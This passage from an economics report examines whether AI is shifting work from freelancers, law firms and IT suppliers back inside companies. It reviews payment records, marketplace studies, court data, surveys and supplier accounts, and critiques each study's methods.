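Better records can also favour outsourcing if they let a buyer check a supplier's results without supervising its workers. Altindag and colleagues base their argument on this in *Routine Work, Firm Boundaries, and the Rise of Local Supplier Entry*. A hospital that employs its own medical coders, who turn patients' records into billing codes, has to hire and supervise them, cover their absences and sort out unusual cases. If it buys the service, the supplier takes on most of these problems, and the hospital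 checks a few measures such as the error rate and turnaround time. Altindag and colleagues call this smaller set of checks a thinner "interface" between buyer and supplier. It works best for structured work, where a few measures capture most of what the buyer cares about.

Trip recorders moved work in-house because they recorded how drivers behaved, which an employer can use to direct its staff. An error rate describes the finished work, so a buyer can write it into a contract without directing the people who do the work.

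Some outsourced services have to stay near the buyer, such as staffing, office support and help with local regulations. Altindag and colleagues therefore expected more new businesses in places with more routine work. They divided the United States into 722 commuting zones, which approximate local labour markets, and measured the share of workers in routine occupations in 2005, which averaged 31.4%. They tracked new businesses through applications for employer tax numbers. To avoid picking up other local conditions, they used only the part of each area's routine share predicted by its 1990 mix of industries.

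For each additional percentage point of routine employment in 2005, an area had 27.8 more business applications per 100,000 residents by 2019, roughly a fifth of the average increase of about 146 over the period. It had about 2.9 more new workplaces with employees per 100,000 residents, a tenth of the effect on applications. The new businesses were not especially promising start-ups, and the local mix of workplaces shifted towards those with one to four employees, as one would expect if many of the new businesses were small suppliers.

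Three further results fit the argument. The effect came from routine office work, not routine manual work. One more point of routine office work was associated with about 43 more applications. The effect barely changed when the researchers accounted for the spread of industrial robots. Areas with more routine work also had more of the industries whose buyer-supplier contracts increasingly mentioned deliverables and performance measures. Loan agreements filed by the same companies showed no such change, so new habits among lawyers are unlikely to explain the change in supplier contracts.

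But Altindag and colleagues did not observe outsourcing directly. They used the share of routine occupations as a stand-in for how easily a contract could specify each task. The contracts come from publicly listed companies and do not show where the work took place. The applications do not show what the new businesses sold or to whom. In an area with much routine office work, a clerk who lost a job to software and started a business selling to households would also count as an application. Given the contract evidence, such cases probably do not explain the whole result, but that evidence does not show how many of the new businesses supplied local firms.

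The study also measures the kind of work in each area, not the technology firms adopted, so it provides little evidence of how much computers contributed. Its data end in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. Since work that is easy to outsource is often easy to automate, the suppliers that gained before 2019 may be among the most exposed to AI.

### How far does the comparison with AI carry?

AI may not affect outsourcing as the internet did, partly because, as Noahpinion warns, it could make suppliers harder to trust. Another reason is that the internet mainly made communication cheaper, whereas AI can also do the work. Broadband could carry a company's timesheets to a payroll supplier in seconds, but somebody still had to work out the pay. AI can do that calculation for the supplier or for the company itself.

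The bookkeeping example shows why this matters. Each step in the table starts from the costs in the row above, and the supplier passes on all its savings.

| | In-house | Bought | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $100,000 + $10,000 = $110,000 | $80,000 + $40,000 = $120,000 | In-house |
| The internet halves coordination costs | $100,000 + $5,000 = $105,000 | $80,000 + $20,000 = $100,000 | Bought |
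| AI halves production costs | $50,000 + $5,000 = $55,000 | $40,000 + $20,000 = $60,000 | In-house |
| AI also halves coordination costs | $50,000 + $2,500 = $52,500 | $40,000 + $10,000 = $50,000 | Bought |

As in the contract-review example, work moves back in-house when both sides' production costs fall by the same percentage and coordination costs stay the same. The French and trucking studies help show what happens when coordination gets cheaper. Neither covers a technology that took over most of the work itself, so they cannot show whether AI will reduce production costs or coordination costs more.

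The earlier studies are more useful as a guide to timing. Baker and Hubbard found a clearer link between on-board computers and ownership after 1992 than before, which they take to mean that firms reorganise some time after they adopt a technology. In the 1994 study, the effect was largest after two to three years, and the French estimates cover five years. Companies have had capable AI agents for less time than that, so a lack of change in data from 2024 or 2025 would be weak evidence that AI has no effect on outsourcing.

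AI is also harder to study than broadband. France Télécom took about eight years to upgrade its exchanges, so researchers could compare towns that had broadband with towns still waiting for it. ChatGPT became available across most of the world within weeks, so researchers usually have to compare work that AI can do with work that it cannot.

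## Have firms replaced freelancers with AI?

A company that no longer needs a freelance writer can stop ordering articles without giving notice or paying severance. Ramp's *AI's first substitution* gives this as one reason to expect AI to affect freelancers before employees. Another is that freelancers usually sell defined tasks, such as a blog post, a logo or a code fix, which need little knowledge of the client's business. A client who has already written a brief can give it to an AI model instead. Employees are harder to replace in this way, because if AI can do a third of a marketing assistant's work, the company still needs somebody to do the rest.

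Freelance work should therefore show early signs of how AI affects outsourcing. Most of the evidence comes from online marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr, where clients post jobs or search for freelancers. This evidence is less useful for understanding large suppliers, whose clients sign multi-year contracts.

### What firms' payments show

Ramp sells corporate cards and bill-payment software, so it can see what its customers buy. In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026), who works for Ramp, used its records from the third quarter of 2021 to the third quarter of 2025. He counted payments to seven marketplaces, including Upwork, Fiverr and Toptal, and to two AI vendors, OpenAI and Anthropic. He kept only firms that had paid a marketplace in both of the first two quarters of 2022, before ChatGPT came out that November.

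| Share of the firms' total spending | Late 2021 | Third quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Freelance marketplaces | 0.66% | 0.14% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 0% | 2.85% |
| Both together | 0.66% | 2.99% |

More than half of the firms that used a marketplace in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing there three years later. Marketplaces' share of a firm's spending can fall just because the firm spends more on other things, so Stevens also looked at growth in the dollars spent on marketplaces. That growth turned negative by the third quarter of 2024 and stayed negative. Part of the fall in the share before then may therefore reflect growth in other spending.

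To link the two changes, Stevens used difference-in-differences. He grouped firms by the share of their spending that went to marketplaces just before ChatGPT's release, expecting the heaviest users to have the most reason to try AI. His reasoning is similar to the argument for a volume threshold. Suppose learning to use AI for writing costs a firm $5,000 in staff time and then saves 60% of its freelancer bill. A firm that spends $2,000 a year on freelancers would not find this worthwhile, while one that spends $100,000 would recover the cost in a month.

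The heaviest users of freelance marketplaces changed their spending most. By the third quarter of 2025, the share of their spending that went to marketplaces had fallen by 15 percentage points relative to the lightest users, and the share that went to AI had risen by 0.8 points. Stevens estimates that these firms added about $0.03 of AI spending for every $1 they cut from marketplaces, while the next-heaviest users added $0.30. He suspects the true rate lies somewhere between the two.

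At those rates, a company that cancels $10,000 of freelance writing spends an extra $300 to $3,000 on AI. But someone still has to write the prompts and edit the drafts. If that takes an employee 100 hours at $50 an hour, it adds $5,000, and most of the saving may disappear. Stevens acknowledges that he cannot see these in-house costs, including pay for any engineers the firm hires to build and maintain its AI systems.

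### How strong is the payments evidence?

The heaviest users already differed from the others before ChatGPT. At the end of 2021, they spent significantly more on marketplaces than in the baseline months of early 2022, so their spending may have been falling anyway. The way firms were grouped could also produce a fall without AI. A firm that was paying for a large freelance project in the spring of 2022 would count as a heavy user, and its share would drop when the project ended.

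The sample also includes firms that stopped buying freelance work but not firms that started. Suppose 100 firms use freelancers in 2022, and by 2025, 50 of them have stopped and 50 others have started. There are still 100 clients, but a researcher who follows only the original firms would count 50.

Stevens calls his groups quartiles, which would put a quarter of the firms in each, but he defines the top group as firms that made at least 75% of their payments to marketplaces. Few firms can have reached that share, since marketplaces received 0.66% of spending overall. If the top group did start at 75% or more, a fall of 15 points is a cut of at most a fifth. If the groups are true quartiles, the top group probably started much lower, and the same fall could mean that its firms gave up most of their freelance spending.

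The $0.03 is uncertain too. Dividing the 0.8-point rise by the 15-point fall gives about $0.05, and Stevens's summary that AI is 20 to 25 times cheaper implies $0.04 to $0.05. The data understate the firms' AI spending because they omit payments to Google, Microsoft and Meta, whose AI products he could not separate from their other sales. The ratio also compares two changes that may be unrelated. A firm that stopped paying a designer because its website was finished, and subscribed to ChatGPT for help with email, would appear to have replaced the designer with AI.

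Finally, Ramp is analysing its own customers, who are unlikely to be typical. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) acknowledge in a later paper, *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, that their sample of Ramp customers probably leans towards technology-minded firms. The direction of Stevens's result is believable because the marketplaces' records also show demand falling for work that AI does well. The exact rate of exchange between freelancers and AI deserves much less confidence.

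### Did these firms outsource less?

Measured by spending, the firms bought more from outside, since freelance marketplaces and AI together grew from 0.66% to 2.99% of their payments. This does not show that the freelancers' work is still done outside the firms. The marketplace share fell by 0.52 points. At $0.03 to $0.30 of AI spending for each dollar cut, replacing that work would account for only 0.02 to 0.16 points, less than 6% of the 2.85-point rise in AI's share. The rest must have paid for something else, such as help for employees with their existing work or AI features in the firms' products.

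As with payslips, the answer depends on which of the three measures of outsourcing one uses. These firms bought less freelance work, but Ramp's records cannot show whether their own staff, an AI vendor or another supplier took over the work, or whether anyone did. The two categories also leave out agencies, consultants and all other outside suppliers, so we can infer little from them about the firms' total outsourcing.

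### What happened on the marketplaces

*Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) studied job posts on a leading freelance platform, with a sample of 1.4 million posts from July 2021 to July 2023, according to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for easily automated writing and coding work had fallen by 21% relative to posts for more manual work, according to *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), a study of Bangladeshi freelancers. Posts for image creation fell by 17% after image generators arrived.

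These are relative changes, which can overstate the loss. For example, if writing and manual work each start with 1,000 posts a month, and writing falls to 869 while manual work rises to 1,100, writing has fallen by 13%, but by 21% relative to manual work. Some of the gap could come from clients moving their budgets from one kind of freelancer to another.

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) found smaller effects on Upwork, where they tracked freelancers instead of job posts. In their Brookings summary, *Is generative AI a job killer?*, they report that freelancers in more exposed occupations won 2% fewer contracts and earned 5% less, so their average contract was worth about 3% less. Experienced freelancers lost more than others. The 2% and 21% falls can both be right because the studies compare different groups and count different things. A client can post a job and hire nobody, so posts and contracts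 can change by different amounts.

Teutloff and co-authors (2025) compared demand for different kinds of freelance skill. According to Complexity Science Hub's *How Is Generative AI Impacting the Freelance Job Market?*, they used more than 3 million job posts from about a year before and after ChatGPT. According to Stevens, they found that demand for skills AI can replace, such as writing and translation, fell by 20% to 50%, while demand for skills such as building chatbots held steady or grew. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) adds that short jobs fell most, and that beginners lost work even in machine-learning programming, where skilled freelancers gained. The fall in short jobs fits the idea that AI first replaces small, clearly specified tasks.

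None of these studies covers more than about a year after ChatGPT's release, and none follows individual clients. If a client finds a good freelancer on Upwork and later pays that person directly, the work disappears from the platform's data even though the client still outsources it.

### Price counts for more and reputation for less

Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, study a much longer period, following 49,610 Upwork freelancers who completed 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. They rated each kind of work by the share of its tasks for which a language model could cut the time by at least half, from 2% for photography to 80% for legal translation. After ChatGPT's release, freelancers in the most exposed work won 7.0% fewer contracts relative to those in unexposed work. The gap was 9.6% in the final year of the data, so the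 effect was still growing more than three years after the release.

Siddiq and Zhang also studied how clients choose freelancers. For each quarter, they built a model that predicts a freelancer's number of contracts from four kinds of information: self-description, education and past jobs, reputation on the platform, and hourly rate. They then measured how much adding each kind of information changes the prediction, averaged over every combination of the other kinds. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's café model uses the same averaging rule to divide the proceeds.

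After ChatGPT, the three kinds of information other than price became 7.8% less important in the most exposed work relative to unexposed work, while price became 1.1% more important. The decline is partly arithmetic, because the importance of the four kinds must add up to predicted demand, which fell. Price's small rise is more informative because it happened despite that fall.

Clients might give price more weight because they take a high rate as a sign of quality, so Siddiq and Zhang checked which freelancers gained. In exposed work, the lead of freelancers with strong profiles over those with weak ones narrowed by about 6% over the whole period and 10% in the final year. Contracts also moved towards cheaper freelancers, by about 8% in the final year, though the estimate for the whole period could be due to chance. Siddiq and Zhang conclude that clients increasingly treat freelancers as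 interchangeable, because AI brings weaker freelancers' work closer to the standard of the best.

In Williamson's theory, this should make outsourcing more attractive. A client who can get similar work from many people has little reason to fear hold-up, spends less time choosing and pays less. Yet contracts for work exposed to AI fell. One explanation is that AI reduced the cost of doing without a freelancer by more than it reduced the cost of hiring one. Another is that the mix of clients changed. If those who cared most about quality stopped using Upwork, the remaining clients would look more sensitive to price even if none of them had become more so. Siddiq and Zhang cannot distinguish between these explanations because they do not observe individual clients.

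Their sample is limited to freelancers who had a contract in 2022 and whose profiles were still visible in March 2026. It leaves out freelancers who closed their accounts, which may make the fall look smaller, and those who first won work after 2022, which may make it look larger. Knowledge at Wharton describes a study of 312,143 freelancers by Yiu, Seamans and Raj, in which many newcomers joined a large platform after ChatGPT. According to Stevens, Jin Liu and co-authors (2023) found that ChatGPT helped freelancers move into programming. So some of the contracts that established freelancers lost may have gone to other freelancers, in which case the clients were still outsourcing.

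### What clients still buy

*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by OpenAI and Upwork, matches 63 categories of freelance work to ChatGPT conversations. For each category, it divides the category's share of ChatGPT use in late 2025 by its share of Upwork posts in early 2023, before most clients had tried ChatGPT. If clients replace freelancers with ChatGPT, categories with a high ratio should shrink as a share of Upwork's posts and those with a low ratio should grow.

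If firms were replacing freelancers with AI, Upwork categories for work people often do in ChatGPT should have lost share of job posts, and the other categories should have gained share. That happened in 43 of the 63 categories, compared with about half expected by chance. Posts for content writing, the clearest case, fell more than twice as fast as Upwork posts overall. Video and animation, which people rarely do in ChatGPT, grew by about a third relative to the rest of the marketplace. Of the 20 exceptions, 14 lost share even though people seldom used ChatGPT for them.

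Web development, for example, lost the most share in the year to early 2026, about two percentage points, but made up less than half a percent of ChatGPT conversations. Clients may be building websites with specialised coding tools instead of a chatbot. Mobile development gained slightly more share than web development lost, so clients may also want apps instead of websites.

The comparison is rough because the ChatGPT sample includes personal conversations, and few people would have paid a freelancer to write, say, a message to their landlord. Chin and colleagues call their results descriptive, and both companies have a commercial interest in how the relationship between AI and freelancing appears.

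They also found that jobs involving AI are larger. Clients offered about 52% more for fixed-price projects that required AI skills or tools than for others in the same category and month. For hourly jobs involving AI, rates were only 1.5% higher, but freelancers worked 41% more hours in the first 90 days. Clients who spend more on AI jobs are therefore mostly paying for more work.

This fits the earlier argument that chains of AI steps weaken the case for buying a single step, such as a product description, more than the case for buying a whole project. But the study compares AI jobs with other jobs, so it cannot show that AI made any client's projects larger. Clients with big budgets may be more likely to ask for AI skills.

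### Upwork's own results

Upwork's accounts show both trends. Upwork (2026) reported that clients spent $914 million on its platform in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $1.02 billion a year earlier, the figure in Quartr's *Upwork (UPWK) Q3 2025 earnings summary* (2026). Spending on freelancers with AI skills rose by 55% to $112 million, which puts it at about $72 million the year before. Subtracting it gives the change in everything else:

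| Client spending on Upwork | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers with AI skills | about $72 million | $112 million | +55% |
| All other work | about $948 million | $802 million | about −15% |
| Total | $1,020 million | $914 million | about −10% |

Growth in AI work offset just over a quarter of the decline in other work. The number of active clients also fell, from 794,000 in the third quarter of 2025 (Upwork, 2025) to 763,000 by mid-2026, while the average client spent more.

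AI may not explain the whole decline. Upwork had identified about 10% of its volume as more exposed to automation, and its chief executive, Hayden Brown, said in August 2026 that this work was disappearing faster than expected, according to PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand*. But the $146 million fall in non-AI work equals about 14% of the previous year's total. Even if all the exposed work had vanished, other work must have fallen too, unless Upwork defined the exposed group too narrowly or now counts some existing work as AI work. Brown also told investors that AI assistants are disrupting the web searches through which clients used to find Upwork. Clients lost this way may have hired freelancers elsewhere.

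AI agents have begun to hire freelancers. Since August 2026, agents have been able to search for freelancers and draft job posts on Upwork through the Model Context Protocol, the connection standard described earlier. Upwork reported that spending on work started this way grew by more than 150% in October, but the feature was only two months old, so the starting amount was probably tiny. If such use keeps growing, it would be early evidence for Shahidi and colleagues' argument that agents make buying cheaper. For example, an agent that gets stuck could hire a person for an hour, a purchase too small to be worth a manager's time to arrange.

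### Did employees take over the work?

Firms that stopped using freelancers might have hired staff to do the same work with AI. Kharazian and colleagues matched Ramp's payment records to workforce records from the data company Revelio Labs for 21,559 American firms. They counted a firm as an AI adopter once it had spent at least $100 on AI vendors in each of three consecutive months, and compared adopters with firms that adopted later.

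The heaviest third of adopters spent an average of about $34 per employee a month and employed 10.2% more people over the first two years than the comparison firms. Their entry-level staff grew by 12%. The other adopters, which spent about $3 per employee a month, showed no detectable change. The heavy users added staff in fields where firms also hire freelancers, including engineering (7.3%) and customer service (6.3%).

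That could be because firms brought freelance work in-house, or because successful firms were growing anyway. Heavy users were mostly small and fast-growing before they adopted AI, and their headcount had already differed from the comparison firms' in 3 of the 11 earlier months that the researchers checked. When Kharazian and colleagues split the firms by sector, the gain was statistically significant only in the information sector, which includes software and media companies. Ramp's records could show whether the firms that cut freelancers were also the ones that hired, but neither of its papers includes that comparison.

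## Have companies moved legal work in-house?

Ramp's payment records show firms buying less freelance work, but not who does that work now. Legal work is easier to trace because court records show who had a lawyer, government surveys show where lawyers work, and law firms report their hours and revenue. In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues, who devised the volume threshold, combined these sources in the closest test so far of whether AI moves expert work in-house. They looked separately at people who go to court, companies that employ lawyers, and law firms.

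### People who go to court without a lawyer

From 2005 to 2022, between 9.5% and 12.1% of civil cases in American federal courts, excluding those brought by prisoners, had at least one party without a lawyer. The share was 11.6% in fiscal year 2022, which ended two months before ChatGPT came out, and 11.4% the year after. It then rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025.

A change in the courts, such as a new filing fee, a backlog or a different way of recording cases, could have caused this rise. To allow for such changes, Zhang and colleagues compared these cases with prisoners' petitions in the same 89 court districts, since few prisoners can use a chatbot. About nine in ten prisoners' petitions involve someone without a lawyer, and that share fell slightly while the non-prisoner share rose. By 2025, the non-prisoner share had risen by 5.2 percentage points, or by 6.6 points relative to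 the prisoner share. The prisoner share had already been falling by about 0.2 points a year before ChatGPT, so part of the 6.6-point difference would have arisen anyway. Removing that earlier trend leaves 5.7 points.

Prisoners are an imperfect comparison group because their self-representation rate of 90% had little room to rise. If lawyers had become too expensive, more ordinary people would have gone to court alone, while the rate among prisoners would hardly have changed. The types of case help to rule out this explanation. Self-representation among plaintiffs rose most in cases that require a long complaint. In civil rights cases it rose from an average of 26% before ChatGPT to 38% in 2025, but in contract and labour cases it rose by less than 3 points. Filings did not rise at all in California's small-claims courts, which use a one-page form. This pattern would be expected if AI had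 made drafting easier. But not all of the recent growth is due to AI. Self-representation in immigration cases rose by 17 points between 2022 and 2025, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a surge in detentions.

Most of these people do not seem to have replaced a lawyer with AI. Non-prisoner cases with a self-represented party grew from 22,234 in 2022 to 41,377 in 2025, but cases in which everyone had a lawyer also grew, from 169,308 to 205,232. Households' inflation-adjusted spending on legal services was 12% above its pre-pandemic trend in 2025, although it was already 9% above it in 2022. Many of the new litigants may be people who would otherwise have given up, like those with claims below $10,000 in the earlier example. The evidence is less clear if the comparison starts in 2019, because there were 3% fewer represented cases in 2025 than in that year.

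Doing the work oneself also doesn't produce the same result. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that courts dismiss AI-assisted complaints more often.

### Where company lawyers work

For companies, Zhang and colleagues used the in-house share, which is the share of privately employed lawyers who work outside the legal-services industry. It rose from 22.8% in 2010 to 28.7% in 2019, and was 29.0% in 2024.

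Nearly all of the increase therefore came before generative AI. Much of it came between 2013 and 2016, and a 2013 change in the government's industry codes may account for some of that. Thomson Reuters' *2026 Report on the State of the US Legal Market* (2026) traces the growth of legal departments to the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, when law firms cut thousands of lawyers and companies hired many of them.

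The 2024 share of 29.0% is below the 32% or so it would have reached if it had kept growing as it did from 2010 to 2019, but above the roughly 27% implied by the flatter trend from 2016 to 2022. Comparing in-house and law-firm employment within each state also shows no clear change after 2022.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether industries that adopted AI faster hired more in-house lawyers. Across 19 sectors, each extra percentage point of businesses using AI was associated with 0.4% fewer in-house lawyers (a coefficient of −0.004), but the standard error was almost three times as large, at 0.011. This gives no sign that AI increased in-house hiring, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large effect. A sector with 10 points more AI use than another could have anything from about a fifth fewer in-house lawyers to about a fifth more. The measure also counts AI use anywhere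 in a business, so a retailer that uses AI to write product descriptions is an adopter even if its lawyers don't use it.

Jobs data can also miss work that moves in-house without new hires. For example, a market might have 100 lawyers, 29 of them in companies and 71 in law firms. The companies then use AI to take over the work of five law-firm lawyers without hiring anyone. The in-house share of lawyers rises to 30.5% if the law firms lay off those five, but stays at 29% if the firms find other work for them.

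The data end in 2024, when AI was much worse at legal work than it is now. The legal AI company Harvey has a benchmark of complete legal assignments, and a model passes an assignment only if it meets every requirement. The best result rose from about 7% in May 2026 to 25% in October. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this lack of reliability is one reason companies have not moved more work in-house. In a separate test on the same benchmark, a model met about 83% of the individual requirements. If an assignment had eight requirements and a model met each of them 83% of the time, it would meet all eight only 23% of the time. Someone, possibly the outside lawyer, has to find out which assignments fall short.

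All three researchers work for micro1, which produced three of the other legal benchmarks they cite. This matters little for their main results, because the figures on courts, jobs and revenue do not depend on benchmarks, and Harvey's test supports the same point about reliability.

Law firms' sales to businesses are a more direct measure of outsourcing than jobs. Adjusted for the price of legal services, these sales fell by about 0.8% a year between 2012 and 2019. In 2025 they were 5.5% higher than if that trend had continued, though companies' in-house legal work could have grown faster still.

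### Why a law firm might charge more as it loses work

The 13% rise in revenue in 2025 mentioned earlier was at the Am Law 100, the 100 American law firms with the highest revenue. At the 50 of them that share their figures with Thomson Reuters, hours rose by only 0.1%, while hourly rates rose by about 9%. Zhang and colleagues show that a premium firm facing cheap AI may raise its prices if the clients who leave are the ones who care most about price.

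Suppose a premium law firm spends $400 on each contract review and charges every client the same price. Ten clients have so much at stake that they would each pay up to $1,000 for a review. Another 20 would each pay up to $700. AI then makes a cheaper law firm good enough for 12 of those 20.

| | Price of $700 | Price of $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 12 clients leave | 30 reviews, $9,000 profit | 10 reviews, $6,000 profit |
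| After they leave | 18 reviews, $5,400 profit | 10 reviews, $6,000 profit |

At first the firm does best by charging $700. Once the 12 clients have left, it does better to charge $1,000 and lose the other eight price-sensitive clients too.

In the full model, clients' price sensitivity varies by degree, and the firm's best markup over its cost is 1 divided by the average price sensitivity of its work. Suppose each $1 price increase loses the firm 0.4% of its price-sensitive work and 0.2% of the rest. If the firm does equal amounts of both, the average is 0.3% and the best markup is 1/0.003, or about $333. If price-sensitive work shrinks to a quarter of the total, the average falls to 0.25% and the best markup rises to $400.

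The result holds only if the premium firm does not respond by using more AI itself, since that would cut its costs and could lower its price. The work that the cheaper firm wins with AI must also be more price-sensitive than the work that stays with the premium firm. Zhang and colleagues give a reason why it might be. Clients can forbid their lawyers to use AI, and they have most reason to do so on high-stakes matters, where they are also most willing to pay for a premium firm. Nobody has yet tested whether clients behave this way.

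The firm in the example also earns less, with revenue falling from $21,000 to $10,000 and profit from $9,000 to $6,000. In this model, a firm that loses clients to a better rival can limit the damage by raising its price, but its profit always falls. Yet the largest firms earned much more in 2025. The departure of price-sensitive clients could explain part of the rise in their rates, but something else must have increased the demand for their work.

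Thomson Reuters attributes the strong demand for legal work to tariffs, new regulation and political upheaval. It also reports that the biggest firms are concentrating on deals for private equity investors, who pay very high fees. This can also raise average rates, even if no client pays more for the same work.

### Did cheaper law firms gain?

In the second half of 2025, hours grew by nearly 5% at midsize firms and by less than 2% at Am Law 100 firms. According to Thomson Reuters, an hour of a lawyer's time cost about $1,000 at the largest firms and about $600 elsewhere, so clients moved routine and moderately complex work to the cheaper firms. As a result, clients paid less per hour on average than in 2024, even though the average firm raised its rates by 7.3%. For example, a client that splits 100 hours evenly between a large firm charging $920 and a midsize firm charging $560 pays an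 average of $740 an hour. If the firms raise their rates to $1,000 and $600 the next year, but the client sends 70 of its 100 hours to the midsize firm, its average falls to $720.

Such moves do not change the firm boundary, but AI may have helped the cheaper firms compete. Zhang and colleagues matched 41 firms with ratings of how well each had integrated AI, based on a survey of their junior lawyers. Firms in the top group earned an average of $1.30 million per lawyer, compared with $1.61 million in the bottom group, so the less expensive firms seem to use AI more. However, clients were already moving work to cheaper firms in 2022, and the fields of law in which AI does best did not lose hours faster after that year. Patent and tax work, where AI scores well, had been shrinking since before ChatGPT.

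The shift to cheaper firms may also be weakening. Thomson Reuters (2026) reported that midsize firms' hours grew 2.6% in the first quarter of 2026, with most of the growth coming from small, specialised practices. Midsize firms also slowed their rate increases to 5.3%, while the Am Law 100 sped theirs up to 9.8% (Thomson Reuters, *Law Firm Financial Index Q1 2026*, 2026). Thomson Reuters' *Q2 2026 LFFI* (2026) reports that by the second quarter, productivity was rising at the larger firms and falling at midsize ones. Law firms usually measure productivity by hours per lawyer, so a midsize firm's productivity would fall if it hired too many lawyers, even if it had as much work as before.

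Overall demand for law firms has grown faster in 2026. LawFuel's *US Law Firm Revenue Jumps 12.4% in First Half of 2026* (2026) reports that hours rose by 4.8% and revenue by 12.4% in the first half of the year at more than 140 firms whose figures the bank Wells Fargo collects. Thomson Reuters had forecast in January that hours would be shrinking by the middle of the year. Some of the new work came from the AI boom, as companies needed lawyers to help them build and finance data centres. A company could therefore use AI to review its own contracts and still send its law firm more work because it is investing in AI.

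### What in-house lawyers say they have done

In-house lawyers describe a much bigger shift than these figures suggest. But most of the many surveys of them ask about plans, and companies with something to sell pay for nearly all the surveys.

In 2024, 58% of legal departments expected to rely less on outside providers because of AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Legal Chiefs Say Gen AI Will Allow Less Reliance on Law Firms* (2024). A year later, the figure was 64% in the survey of 657 professionals discussed earlier, according to Everlaw's *64% of In-House Counsel Expect GenAI to Reduce Reliance on Outside Counsel* (2025). Two 2026 surveys, one by Everlaw and one by Axiom, a company that supplies lawyers to legal departments, also ask what has already happened. Everlaw's *In-House Innovation Report* (2026) covers the 300 American professionals mentioned earlier. Axiom's survey, described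 in Taylor's *9 in 10 in-house legal teams move or consider moving work* (2026), covers 750 people who decide legal budgets at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. An earlier Axiom survey, summarised in *80% of In-House Teams Plan to Bring Law Firm Work Back In-House*, covers 516 legal leaders in eight countries.

| Survey | Already happening | Planned or expected |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Law, 2024 | | 58% expect to rely less on outside providers |
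| Everlaw, 2025 | | 64% expect to rely less on law firms |
| Axiom, early 2026 | | 80% plan to bring law-firm work in-house |
| Everlaw, October 2026 | 54% send less work to law firms because of AI | Another 44% expect to within a year |
| Taylor, on Axiom's December 2026 survey | 56% are moving work in-house | 89% are moving work to "flexible talent" or considering it |

The plans are often smaller than the headlines suggest. *Law firms on notice* (Robbie, 2026) reports that in Axiom's earlier survey, 55% of departments planned to move up to a quarter of their law-firm work within two years, and another 34% planned to move up to 40%. "Up to a quarter" can mean very little. The plans also included moving work to alternative legal providers, which are outside suppliers too, and to flexible talent, meaning lawyers whom a company brings in for a limited time, often through a supplier such as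 Axiom. A company that replaces its law firm with Axiom's lawyers is still outsourcing.

Everlaw's 54% is the best evidence that legal departments have already cut back. But Everlaw did not publish how much less they send out, and the increase in law firms' hours suggests that the cuts are small. If all clients bought equal amounts and 54% of them cut their orders by 10%, the other 46% would have to buy about 22% more for total hours to grow by 4.8%. More likely, many respondents meant that they send out less than they would have without AI, while their total need for legal work grew. The cuts may also be in work that the largest firms do little of. Everlaw's chief legal officer, Gloria Lee, expects the losses to be mostly in low-value tasks for which clients needed extra staff, according to Pasternak.

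Other surveys also raise doubts about how far AI has replaced law firms. In Bloomberg Law's *Legal Teams Lean More on Outside Providers and AI, Survey Shows* (2026), 47% of legal chiefs said they rely on outside providers to handle increases in work and risk, up from 32% a year earlier, and 39% said they use AI for this. These results also suit the survey's sponsors, a legal technology company and the consulting firm FTI, which sells services to legal departments. Axiom's *Legal AI is Everywhere* (2026) reports that only 7% of legal departments have gone from trying AI out to using it and measuring the results across the organisation, and that 83% cannot show whether last year's spending on it paid off. This result is more believable than most because it goes against Axiom's interest in telling clients that AI lets them leave their law firms.

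In a survey of 510 legal and finance chiefs by Axiom (2026), 59% said their law firms had raised fees while selling AI as an added benefit. Higher fees lower the volume of legal work at which moving it in-house saves money, so more companies should reach that threshold in the next few years.

### Work that moves in part

Cost is only one reason companies give for keeping work with a law firm. IPWatchdog's *Insourcing of Corporate IP Work in the Age of AI*, an article on patents and trademarks, lists having too little work to justify the change, as the volume threshold would predict. It also lists habit and the protection an outside firm gives employees if something goes wrong. Even with AI, a manager who hired a well-known law firm is less likely to be fired over a lost case than one who handled it in-house.

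The article predicts that companies will instead split the work with outside lawyers. For a patent on a small product improvement, the company's staff could use AI to collect the idea from its engineers, describe the invention and prepare a drafting package. Outside lawyers would still write the patent's claims, decide where to file, and check the quality.

Such a division could explain why surveys and law firms' hours seem to conflict. Suppose a law firm used to spend 30 hours on each application and now spends 20 because the client sends a better draft. The client's lawyers would rightly say they had moved work in-house. But if AI also helps them find inventions they used to miss, as Lee says it does at Everlaw, the client might file 12 applications a year instead of 8, and the law firm would still bill 240 hours.

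## Are firms outsourcing less IT, customer support and software?

Suppliers of IT services face more pressure than law firms, whose hours rose in 2026 even though many clients said they were sending them less work. Far more money is also at stake. India's IT industry writes and maintains software and handles office work for companies around the world, and it takes in $315 billion a year, according to Ishwarbharath B and colleagues. Executives told them in August 2026 that customers were using AI to bring some tasks in-house, so suppliers were losing that work entirely. We can't tell from the executives' remarks how much work has gone, but the companies' accounts help narrow it down.

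### What the large IT suppliers sold

EconoTimes' *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (2026) compares four companies' revenue in the quarter that ended in September 2026 with their revenue in the previous quarter, holding exchange rates constant.

| | Revenue growth | Contracts signed | Change in staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) | 0.5% | $9.6 billion | +4,258 |
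| Infosys | 1.2% | $5.2 billion (large deals only) | +4,480 |
| HCLTech | 2.3% | $3.3 billion (new deals only) | +6,450 |
| Wipro | 0% | $2.6 billion | −6,716 |

The value of signed contracts is a poor guide to how much work clients want. A client that renews at a 25% discount still adds to the total, and the supplier earns the money over several years. At Infosys, 62% of the $5.2 billion in signed contracts was new business, and the other $2 billion or so was renewals.

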